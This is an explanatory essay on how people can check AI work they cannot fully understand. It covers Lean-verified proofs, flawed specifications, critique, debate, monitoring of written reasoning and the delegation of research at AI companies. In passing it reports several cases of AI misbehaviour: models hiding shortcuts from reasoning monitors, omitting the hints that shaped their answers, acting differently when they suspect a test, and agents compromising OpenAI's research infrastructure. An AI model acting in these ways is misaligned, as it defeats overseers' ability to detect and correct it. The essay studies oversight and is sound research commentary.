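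Sometimes people can't tell who made a mistake even after they see the outcome. Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once. When the launch fails, the worker who built a backup connector may never find out whether the connector was at fault.

One reader of the post objected that researching popular products mostly turns up clever features the reader had not noticed. The same reader added that a buyer only needs a product to improve their life, even if it has flaws. Others suggested giving AI systems tasks that are easy to check and rejecting anything a reviewer cannot follow.

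Rejecting unclear work is a powerful method. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, but a customer who needs one that does can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one.

This works only if reviewers recognize when they might be wrong. Dissanayake's participants were usually confident about the programs whose defects they had missed, although one reader had expected such confident mistakes to be rare with a good reviewer. The hospital's analyst would also have no reason to send back the agent's report, since every line of it is clear.

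Wentworth and Christiano disagree partly about how much of the world's work is easy to check, like a Sudoku solution, and how much is hard to check, like a refrigerator. Wentworth thinks researchers could test this, but it would take a lot of work because they would have to investigate many products and projects in depth. Mathematics is a better place to look for reliable checks, because people can often state exactly what they want to know.

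### What Lean certifies

A proof checker is a program that mechanically confirms that each step of a formal proof follows. Lean, the checker behind the best-known machine-checked proofs of 2026, works roughly like this:

1. A person or a model writes the statement in Lean's language, along with a definition of every term that Lean's libraries do not already define.
2. They write a proof, which can use theorems that Lean has already checked.
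3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps. A small central program, the kernel, confirms that each one follows by a fixed rule, and rejects the proof if any does not.
4. On request, Lean lists the axioms that the proof depends on, which are the statements it assumes without proof.

Nobody has to trust the proof's author or follow the argument. This helps greatly with proofs too long or difficult for most readers. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's first proof, in 1993, contained an error (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). The published version ran to 129 pages and took months to verify.

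In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude finished a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude did not discover a new argument. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to produce such a proof, writes in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that Claude followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, while his own project was using a more modern one.

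In October, the proof checker Lean checked a proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built, and the classification lists every one. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

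The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, besides many small slips. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) says in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. This is good evidence for checking without understanding, because the specialists who built the classification understood it very well and the published argument was still flawed.

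For both theorems, people had understood a proof long before Lean checked one. This was not true of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October, with a version for Lean to check. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. With a proof like this, mathematicians can know that a result is true before any of them understands why.

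### Reading the statement

Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot confirm that the statement says what people meant.

A proof checker such as Lean protects people from misstated theorems that claim too much, but not from ones that claim too little. If someone writes out Fermat's Last Theorem and forgets the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so Lean will not accept a proof of it. But if they accidentally require *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, Lean will accept a proof of a line or two, because no such number exists and the statement has no cases to cover.

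Real mistakes can be harder to see. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and in Mathlib, its main mathematical library, dividing a number by zero also gives 0. These conventions make proofs easier to write, but a familiar-looking formula may not mean what a mathematician would expect.

Anthropic took precautions against such mistakes. According to *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, from the Chinese outlet 量子位, a comparison program confirmed that Claude had proved Fermat's Last Theorem exactly as it is stated in Mathlib. A reader can therefore ignore the 13 million lines and read only that short statement, which requires little more than knowing what a power is.

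Readers need to know much more to check the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, because it has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If one definition were accidentally so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless, and a reader would need to know group theory to notice the mistake.

Readers also have to check the axioms. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and was written years before anyone had a complete formal proof. To leave out proofs, van Doorn openly added an axiom that every statement is true, which would also make Lean accept that 1 equals 2. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean can quickly list the axioms a proof uses, but a reader has to know to request the list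 and know what it should contain.

When mathematicians made an earlier attempt to formalize part of the classification, one of their main difficulties was judging whether the formal text kept the meaning of its source. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes the system they used, which worked directly from the original books and papers and produced more than 994,000 lines of code. When the system came to a doubtful case, it stopped and passed the case to a person.

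### A correct proof of the wrong specification

Programmers can use proof checkers too. They write a specification and prove that the program meets it for every permitted input. Tests cover only some inputs, so a proof is much stronger evidence, although the specification itself can be wrong.

Suppose the hospital's file contains accidental duplicates, and the managers want a program that provably removes them. They first specify that no patient number may appear twice in the result. A program that deletes the entire file meets this specification, so they add that every patient number in the original file must still appear, with a record copied from the original. A model writes a program that keeps each patient's first record and deletes the rest, and Lean accepts the proof.

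The hospital records a return as a second stay by the same patient, so the program deletes every return and the return rate falls to zero. The proof contains no mistake, but the specification should have ruled out duplicate stays rather than duplicate patients.

The managers would probably notice a rate of zero. They would find it harder to notice the flaw in a specification that requires counting the returns within thirty days of each discharge. A program can provably meet that specification and still report the false fall in returns, because the specification omits the export date.

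Wentworth considers a similar case, in which a contractor sends him a large program. He says that writing a formal statement of what he wants would take at least as much work as writing the program, assuming he understood what he wanted well enough to state it. He also expects security experts to be suspicious of the assumptions behind any proof that the program is secure.

He is too pessimistic about some programs. A sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains the same items as its input, however complicated the program is. Models can also draft specifications, so the effort of writing them is less of an obstacle than it was. But someone has to judge the draft, which requires knowing what the program is for. Formal verification can greatly reduce how much a person has to understand, but they still need to understand the program's purpose, because steering depends on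 it.

### The objection of the Fields medallists

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding (quoted in KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, 2026). In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new method in doing so. The medallists also fear that the "mass production" of AI proofs endangers the human culture of mathematics, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026).

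Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, had raised a related concern in April. He said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risk losing the direct experience of understanding mathematics.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration within five days, but some mathematicians were unconvinced. *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains replies by Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, and M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. Both agree that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. Nguyen argues that understanding has always been selective. He says mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, so building on machine-checked proofs gives them more tools. Doğan says that universities and journals have rewarded the production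 of papers for decades, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at what mathematicians were rewarding.

Nguyen's reply resembles Hardwig's defence of relying on experts, and it is a good reason to use a checked theorem without studying the proof. But it doesn't help mathematicians decide which theorem to try to prove next. A checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that the conjecture is true, but people who want to know what else the new construction could do have to understand it, or ask a model and trust the answer. The medallists can therefore accept that verification catches errors and still doubt that it is an adequate basis for guiding research. The organizers of one leading computer science conference already ask authors to show that they understand their own papers.

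### Critique and debate

Lean cannot check whether a business plan is good or a summary is fair, because nobody can state those standards formally. For such work, researchers have proposed using models to help people judge other models. This is a form of scalable oversight, the term for methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge unaided.

In critique, one model looks for faults in another's work and a person decides whether they are real. The alignment researcher Jan Leike explains the idea in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Finding a subtle bug in a large program is very difficult, but if a model points to a possible bug, a person can much more easily judge whether it is real, though they still have to understand the fault.

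Early experiments with model-written critiques were encouraging. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that the critiques helped people find about 50 percent more flaws in summaries. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading. People found the intended flaw in 27 percent of these without help and in 45 percent with it, so they still missed it most of the time. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) tested a model trained to criticize code. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. But the model also reported bugs that did not exist, and someone who cannot read code would have trouble dismissing those.

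In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. A long argument for a false conclusion must contain a bad step, and the opponent has a strong incentive to point it out. The judge can then rule on that step without following the rest.

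For example, one model might tell the hospital's managers that the new procedure works, and its opponent might reply that many patients in the last month had not yet had thirty days to return. The managers can settle the dispute without statistics by looking up the export date. However, both models might overlook the issue, and the managers would then hear a polished debate about something else.

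Experimenters have mostly tested debate with reading questions, where the debaters can see and quote a passage that the judge cannot see. An early study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), found that short arguments for both sides did not help people answer. Longer exchanges worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), which used human debaters. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who heard no arguments.

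In these experiments, the judges mainly lacked information, which a short quotation could often supply. Judges who lack expertise or already have strong opinions are a harder test. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 10 percent overall compared with a single AI adviser, but by 15.2 percent for people with mainstream views and only 4.7 percent for sceptics.

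The participants in Jones's experiments heard only one model argue for one answer. An opposing model might also have helped them, but the experiments did not test this.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols such as debate in production. They also expect the amount of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. Debate would not solve that problem if a person had to judge every dispute.

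### Who checks the checker

People can save more time by letting a model judge the work too. AI companies already have models review much of the code that other models write. An automated check can also do better than a tired person, as Anthropic's did at blocking dangerous commands.

A model used to check another model may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A second checking model may therefore add little evidence, just as agreement among Goldman's experts adds little when they all follow one leader.

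Training can also introduce shared errors. Pachocki says that when developers train models to behave well, an AI usually judges whether the behaviour follows the written principles. If that AI misreads a principle, the new model can learn the same misreading, and a checker built from either model may approve behaviour that reflects it.

Adding more checkers raises the question of who checks them. Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), studied games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. They set the strength gap at 400 Elo points, which in chess would mean the stronger player scores about 91 percent. The overseer succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate, but only 10 percent in a game about finding a backdoor in code. Success rates fell further as the gap grew.

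The chain of checkers has to end in something that people can judge for themselves. In Lean, this is the kernel, which is small enough for experts to inspect and which other programs can double-check. In a debate, it may be a quotation or a date that the judge can look up.

With an ordinary checking model, the chain of checks can end in a test with planted faults. If someone hides 100 faults in finished work and the checker finds 90, that person learns something about the checker's reliability without understanding how it works. But people can plant only the kinds of fault they think of. A team that has never considered export dates will not test for errors in them, and the managers' ten old files did not cover them either.

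### A model's account of itself

People could try to find out how the model produced its work instead of checking the work itself. Automated interpretability uses language models to explain a language model's inner workings, which have far too many parts for people to examine by hand.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 text along with how strongly one neuron (a small computing unit) in the older model GPT-2 had responded to each word. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation, for example, that the neuron responds to references to films. A simulator, also based on GPT-4, then used only the explanation to predict how the neuron would respond to other text. The explanation scored higher the more closely these predictions matched the neuron's actual responses.

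This tests an explanation by applying it to a new case, much as Hills would test a person. Only just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found high error rates even among the best explanations.

Those models are now old, but Pachocki writes that there is still no description of a model's overall behaviour that people can fully understand. Since a model writes the explanations, anyone who relies on them needs to know how well they predict the model's behaviour.

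Reading a model's written reasoning is a much easier way to check its work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can search it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI has tried to avoid rewarding or punishing what its models write in this reasoning, so that training gives them no incentive to hide anything. But Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any.

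The written reasoning may also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model used them. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time on average.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that mistakenly subjected the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Someone who counted only the open mentions would have greatly overestimated the model's improvement.

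Google cites this example to explain why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. This was only one training run, and most of the shortcuts still appeared in the text. But readers could not have discovered from the text alone that it had become less reliable. They also needed to know how Google had trained the model and to have another way of detecting shortcuts.

The checks differ in how much understanding they leave to the person:

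| Check | What it covers | What a person still has to understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Applying fixed rules, as with a Sudoku or a factorisation** | Whether the answer meets the rules | What the rules are and why meeting them is enough |
| **Tests** | Whether the program behaves correctly in the cases tried | Which cases matter and which ones the tests leave out |
| **Proof checker** | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement from its axioms | Whether the statement, definitions and axioms say what people meant |
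| **Verified software** | Whether the program meets its specification for every permitted input | What the program is for and whether the specification captures it |
| **Critique by a model** | The faults that the model points out | Whether each fault is real, and what the critic tends to miss |
| **Debate** | The points on which the debaters disagree | Enough to settle the disputed point, and what neither side has raised |
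| **Approval by another model** | The kinds of fault that the checker can detect | How often it misses faults, and whether it shares the first model's blind spots |
| **Automated interpretability** | What some parts of the model appear to respond to | How well the explanations predict behaviour, and how much of the model they cover |
| **Written reasoning** | The reasoning that the model puts into words | How training shaped the text, and what the model can do without writing it down |

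## What researchers at AI companies still understand of their own work

AI companies use their current models to build and test the next ones. If researchers lose track of that work, the mistakes they miss can end up in a new model or in the tests meant to show whether it is safe. Suppose an agent writes a program to measure how often a new model refuses to help build weapons, and the program counts every request that timed out as a refusal. The program runs without errors, and the model looks safer than it is. A researcher who knew how the program worked might ask how many requests had timed out, but the refusal rate alone would give no reason to ask.

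Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws like this are expensive to fix once they have affected a trained model, because the company has to train it again. The company may also never find them.

### How much the companies delegate

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. But the quantity matters for oversight, because engineers who wanted to review everything as carefully as before would have about eight times as much to read. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up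 with what Claude writes.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research and development AI performs. At Anthropic, Claude "led" about 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

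IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic produced these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated that work was. The 26 percent figure is therefore largely Claude's own estimate of its role.

Some of the delegated work is research on oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored progress on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance (0 percent) to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers (100 percent). Two people working for about a week reached 23 percent. The agents reached 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about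 $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys, and researchers could not have learned this from the score alone.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour day a person works. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as three days of "research output", but the figure counts the hours agents ran, whether or not they produced anything useful.

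In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October agents had completed, without any help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. By then the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day, compared with just over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents' abilities were very uneven. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. A researcher who didn't know this could easily trust an agent with a task it would probably fail.

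Outsiders have trouble checking how far the work has changed. The evaluation organization METR had extensive access to Anthropic while preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous.

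### Output, interventions and understanding

These figures measure how much work the agents did, how often it succeeded and how often a person stepped in, but they don't measure what researchers understand.

Human interventions come closest to measuring how much researchers still understand. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. People were evidently paying attention, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the figure does not separate those who understood the code from those who saw a failure and told the agent to try again. Someone can paste an error message into a chat several times without learning what caused the error.

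A fall in interventions is just as ambiguous. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude less and less, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another Claude model judges that Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. Most of a rise this large probably comes from better models. But a researcher who stops noticing mistakes also stops correcting them, so some sessions may count as successes because nobody looked closely. The tired user whom Mitchell and colleagues describe made an agent appear to improve in the same way.

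Anthropic also publishes figures on how it monitors its agents. One automated system checks actions before agents carry them out. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to IT之家. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Models select about 50 of these, or roughly one in 2,000, for people to read. This may be a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour, but it would probably not expose the faulty test of refusals, because an agent that miscounts timeouts has not done anything that looks dangerous.

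Both companies say that people still make the most important decisions. OpenAI says its staff set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model, and that high-level planning accounts for very little of what its agents write. But these decisions depend on what staff know about the results, and agents increasingly run the experiments, analyse them and write the summaries. A research director choosing between two projects could therefore pick the wrong one because a summary was faulty.

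Models may also become better at making such decisions. Anthropic chose 129 moments when one of its researchers had followed an unproductive lead, and asked models what they would have done next. By April 2026, its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model in November. The test does not show that Claude has better judgement overall, because it included only moments when the researcher had gone wrong and used Claude as the judge. But it suggests that researchers will be tempted to delegate more of these choices.

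### What staff say

In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews. It described a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it too much. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so most were still closely involved. Some worried about losing skills, but one engineer thought that talk of getting rusty wrongly assumed programming would someday go back to how it used to be.

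That reply is a good answer to someone who wants to keep writing code by hand for its own sake, but it doesn't resolve the paradox, because engineers who never write code again still have to judge it.

Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher and one of the early developers of Lean, warns in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (Selsam, 2026) that people in the field are "losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues quote the next passage, where he says that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

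Being unable to read code is a different problem from being unwilling to. Selsam may still be able to read the code but have decided that it is no longer worth his time, as the workers in Huang and colleagues' model do when the effort of checking outweighs the benefit. He could then start reading it again if he had a reason to, but a researcher who had lost the ability could not, at least not quickly. Selsam says both are happening but gives no examples that would show how much of each.

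In his statement, Selsam mainly argues that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that they will behave well whenever they suspect a test, so researchers will learn little about how they would behave if nobody could control them. He also fears that models may soon give systematically biased advice about alignment. Researchers who own their work have some chance of noticing bad advice, because they can compare it with what they know. If Selsam is right about both problems, each makes the other worse.

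Selsam says models have greatly accelerated coding, but people are still the bottleneck in other work, such as designing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. This work requires them to think about what results mean, so it may preserve some of the understanding they lose by not reading code.

Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, describes a similar change in posts that Bodkin and colleagues quote. Roon writes that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's model, to read what the first copy produced. Roon thinks people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

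An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* says that on days when everything works, their own contribution seems pointless. On days when everything breaks, they realize that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This fits Lin and colleagues' view that a loss of understanding stays hidden until something fails. But the employee is describing a feeling, and people often feel lost when they start a difficult repair, even in systems they built by hand.

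Others sound quite comfortable. One had not written any code for about five months and called the change "a crazy adventure". Another had Claude carry out a project over a day or two and said the results would have been mildly impressive from a junior colleague, so that person was clearly still judging the work. However, Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, and people who have lost track of their work without realizing it would also report no trouble.

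The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that Pachocki typed all his code himself, without even using autocomplete, until about a year before the article. He now lets AI spend a weekend running experiments that used to take him a week to code, but he does not trust it with complex design. He learned to program by hand, which presumably helps him judge which work to trust AI with. Researchers who start their careers with agents will have to learn to make that judgment some other way.

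Some staff keep track of agents without trying to follow everything they do. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption. In the last stage, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception", meaning that they set the goals and look only at cases that something has flagged. He placed Anthropic one stage earlier, where people already manage by exception. This method saves a lot of reading, but the faulty refusal test would never reach a person, because nothing about it would look exceptional. Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither stage includes a check on whether people understand the work.

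Agents can also leave a record of their work. The online publication Every describes a night at OpenAI when an agent ran into a technical problem while the researcher and the engineer on call were asleep. The agent worked through possible causes and fixes, wrote down what it was doing, and had the data ready by morning. The engineer could have read this record and learned from it, but no longer needed to.

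Researchers may also lose some of the understanding they used to get from one another. OpenAI reports that fewer people come to the sessions where teams help with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee misses the small favours colleagues used to exchange, because each created "a little mutual awareness". When an engineer helped a researcher fix a script, the engineer learned something about the experiment, which may not happen if Claude fixes it. Hardwig's physicists could rely on one another because somebody understood each part, but it becomes less certain that somebody does as people stop asking each other for help.

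People can still stop the models. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Nobody needed to understand every line of the agents' code to do this. However, Selsam argues that even someone who knew about all the security mistakes behind the recent incidents would not have predicted how the agents behaved, which included sacrificing themselves for the good of the group. Stopping agents after they have done damage is weaker oversight than anticipating what they will do.

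### Code review in open-source projects

Companies have not published data on how carefully their staff review AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source projects, whose code and reviews anyone can read, belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with October 2025 to June 2026. Contributors to these projects propose changes, and other people can comment on particular lines before the project accepts them.

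By the second quarter of 2026, about 17 percent of proposed changes carried traces of AI use, such as a label that a coding agent adds automatically. The true share must be higher, because many tools leave no trace. Among 337 regular contributors, the median code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to about 17,700.

The researchers counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They analysed 42 extremely prolific accounts separately. The results for everyone else were:

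| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Accepted changes that another person reviewed** | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| **The same, giving projects with more core contributors more weight** | 70–74% | 78% | 78% |
| **Comments per 1,000 lines reviewed** | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| **Average lines per reviewed change** | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| **Average comments per reviewed change** | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

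People were still reviewing changes about as often as before. But comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 percent of the early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 36 percent for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that reviewers are paying less attention.

The last two rows, derived from the paper's monthly totals, make the fall look less dramatic. Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments per change than in 2024, and the rest of the drop is due to changes getting longer. Longer changes may not need proportionally more comments, particularly if much of the extra length is routine. The researchers counted every line, including those in automatically generated files that nobody would normally read.

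Comments per line fell almost as much for changes without detected AI use. Some of these changes probably did involve AI. Reviewers may also have had less time for each change because there was so much more code, which would fit the paper's argument that volume overwhelms oversight. But the data cannot separate these explanations from others. For example, projects may have adopted AI reviewers that point out faults before a person has to, and the study excluded automated reviewers' comments from its count of human comments.

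The gap in review rates is even weaker evidence. In June 2026, people reviewed 79 percent of the changes without detected AI use and 71 percent of the changes with it, counting every change equally. The gap disappears when projects with more core contributors get more weight. It therefore seems to depend on which projects accept the most AI-written changes, not on reviewers generally treating those changes differently.

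People reviewed about half of the changes from prolific accounts in early 2024, but only 20 percent in June 2026. In projects active throughout the study, however, they still reviewed 44 percent that June. Most of the apparent drop came from newer or less consistently active projects.

Even a real fall in comments would not prove that reviewers understood less. A reviewer may leave no comment because the code is clear, or because they asked an agent about it privately. Another may comment on variable names without knowing what the program does. Comments are still informative, since earlier research found that participation in reviews predicts how many defects turn up after release. But the researchers say that a change in such measures proves nothing about comprehension, so they propose examining the people responsible directly.

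Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI may also understand either more or less of their own work than open-source developers do. Their engineers work together every day and have more reason to learn how the whole system works. But they also delegate more to language models and face strong pressure to release models quickly. The study makes it plausible that human review is under strain at these companies, but does not estimate how much their staff still understand.

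### Automated review

The companies' main answer is that models can review code too, and sometimes catch what people miss. In the interview *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, an OpenAI employee says the company built an automated reviewer after human review became a bottleneck. The tool works out what a change is meant to do and checks whether the code does it. It found problems that some of the company's best reviewers would have needed hours to find, and staff were upset when it stopped working because it had made them feel safer.

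A Claude model now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they take effect. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the result is good evidence that Anthropic should use automated review alongside human review.

The test is not evidence that automated review can replace human review, because it included only bugs that people had missed. Suppose a company's code contains 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 70. Adding an automated reviewer that catches a third of the remaining 30 reduces the number that reach users from 30 to 20. If the company then drops human review, the result depends on how many of the other 70 the automated reviewer would catch. If it catches 50 of them, it catches 60 in total, and 40 bugs reach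 users, which is 10 more than with human review alone.

Anthropic's test does not show how Claude would do on those 70, though it may do very well. The results also don't show how many false alarms the reviewer raised. Engineers had written the code in which Claude found the bugs, but Claude now writes most of the code, so a Claude reviewer may make the same mistakes as the author.

The test also covers only mistakes that eventually caused an incident. When a website breaks, users complain and engineers look for the cause. If a program counts timeouts as refusals, nobody complains, so the mistake never enters the list of past bugs on which the company tests its reviewer. An automated reviewer might well notice that mistake, since it is visible in the code. But if the researchers asked for the wrong thing, such as a test that covers the wrong kinds of request, the reviewer has nothing to correct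 because the code does what they asked.

Kahn quotes Pachocki as writing that the core challenge in automating AI research is to do it "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". A better automated reviewer helps with this if researchers use the time it saves to think about what their experiments should test, but if they start more agents instead, they will have even more work to keep track of. OpenAI's figures show agent use rising quickly, but not how its researchers use the time they save.

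## Ways to keep human understanding while delegating

People who delegate work can try to protect their understanding of it by slowing down when they review a model's output, continuing to practise the work, or letting someone else test what they know. Mitchell and colleagues sort their proposals into six categories. Strategic friction, decision design and behavioural monitoring mostly concern the moment when a person approves or rejects something. Training, scheduling and role design concern how an organization arranges people's work over months. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these because they think no single remedy is enough.

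### Making people think before they approve

Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too quickly. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether similar interruptions, known as cognitive forcing, make people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes.

They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 percent of the meals. Under the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the forcing designs, they had to commit to their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

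| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Right answers, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right answers when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people who saw a wrong suggestion still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs barely changed the total number of right answers. The totals imply that people under the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67 percent compared with 72 percent. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show whether committing to an answer first works better than a delay.

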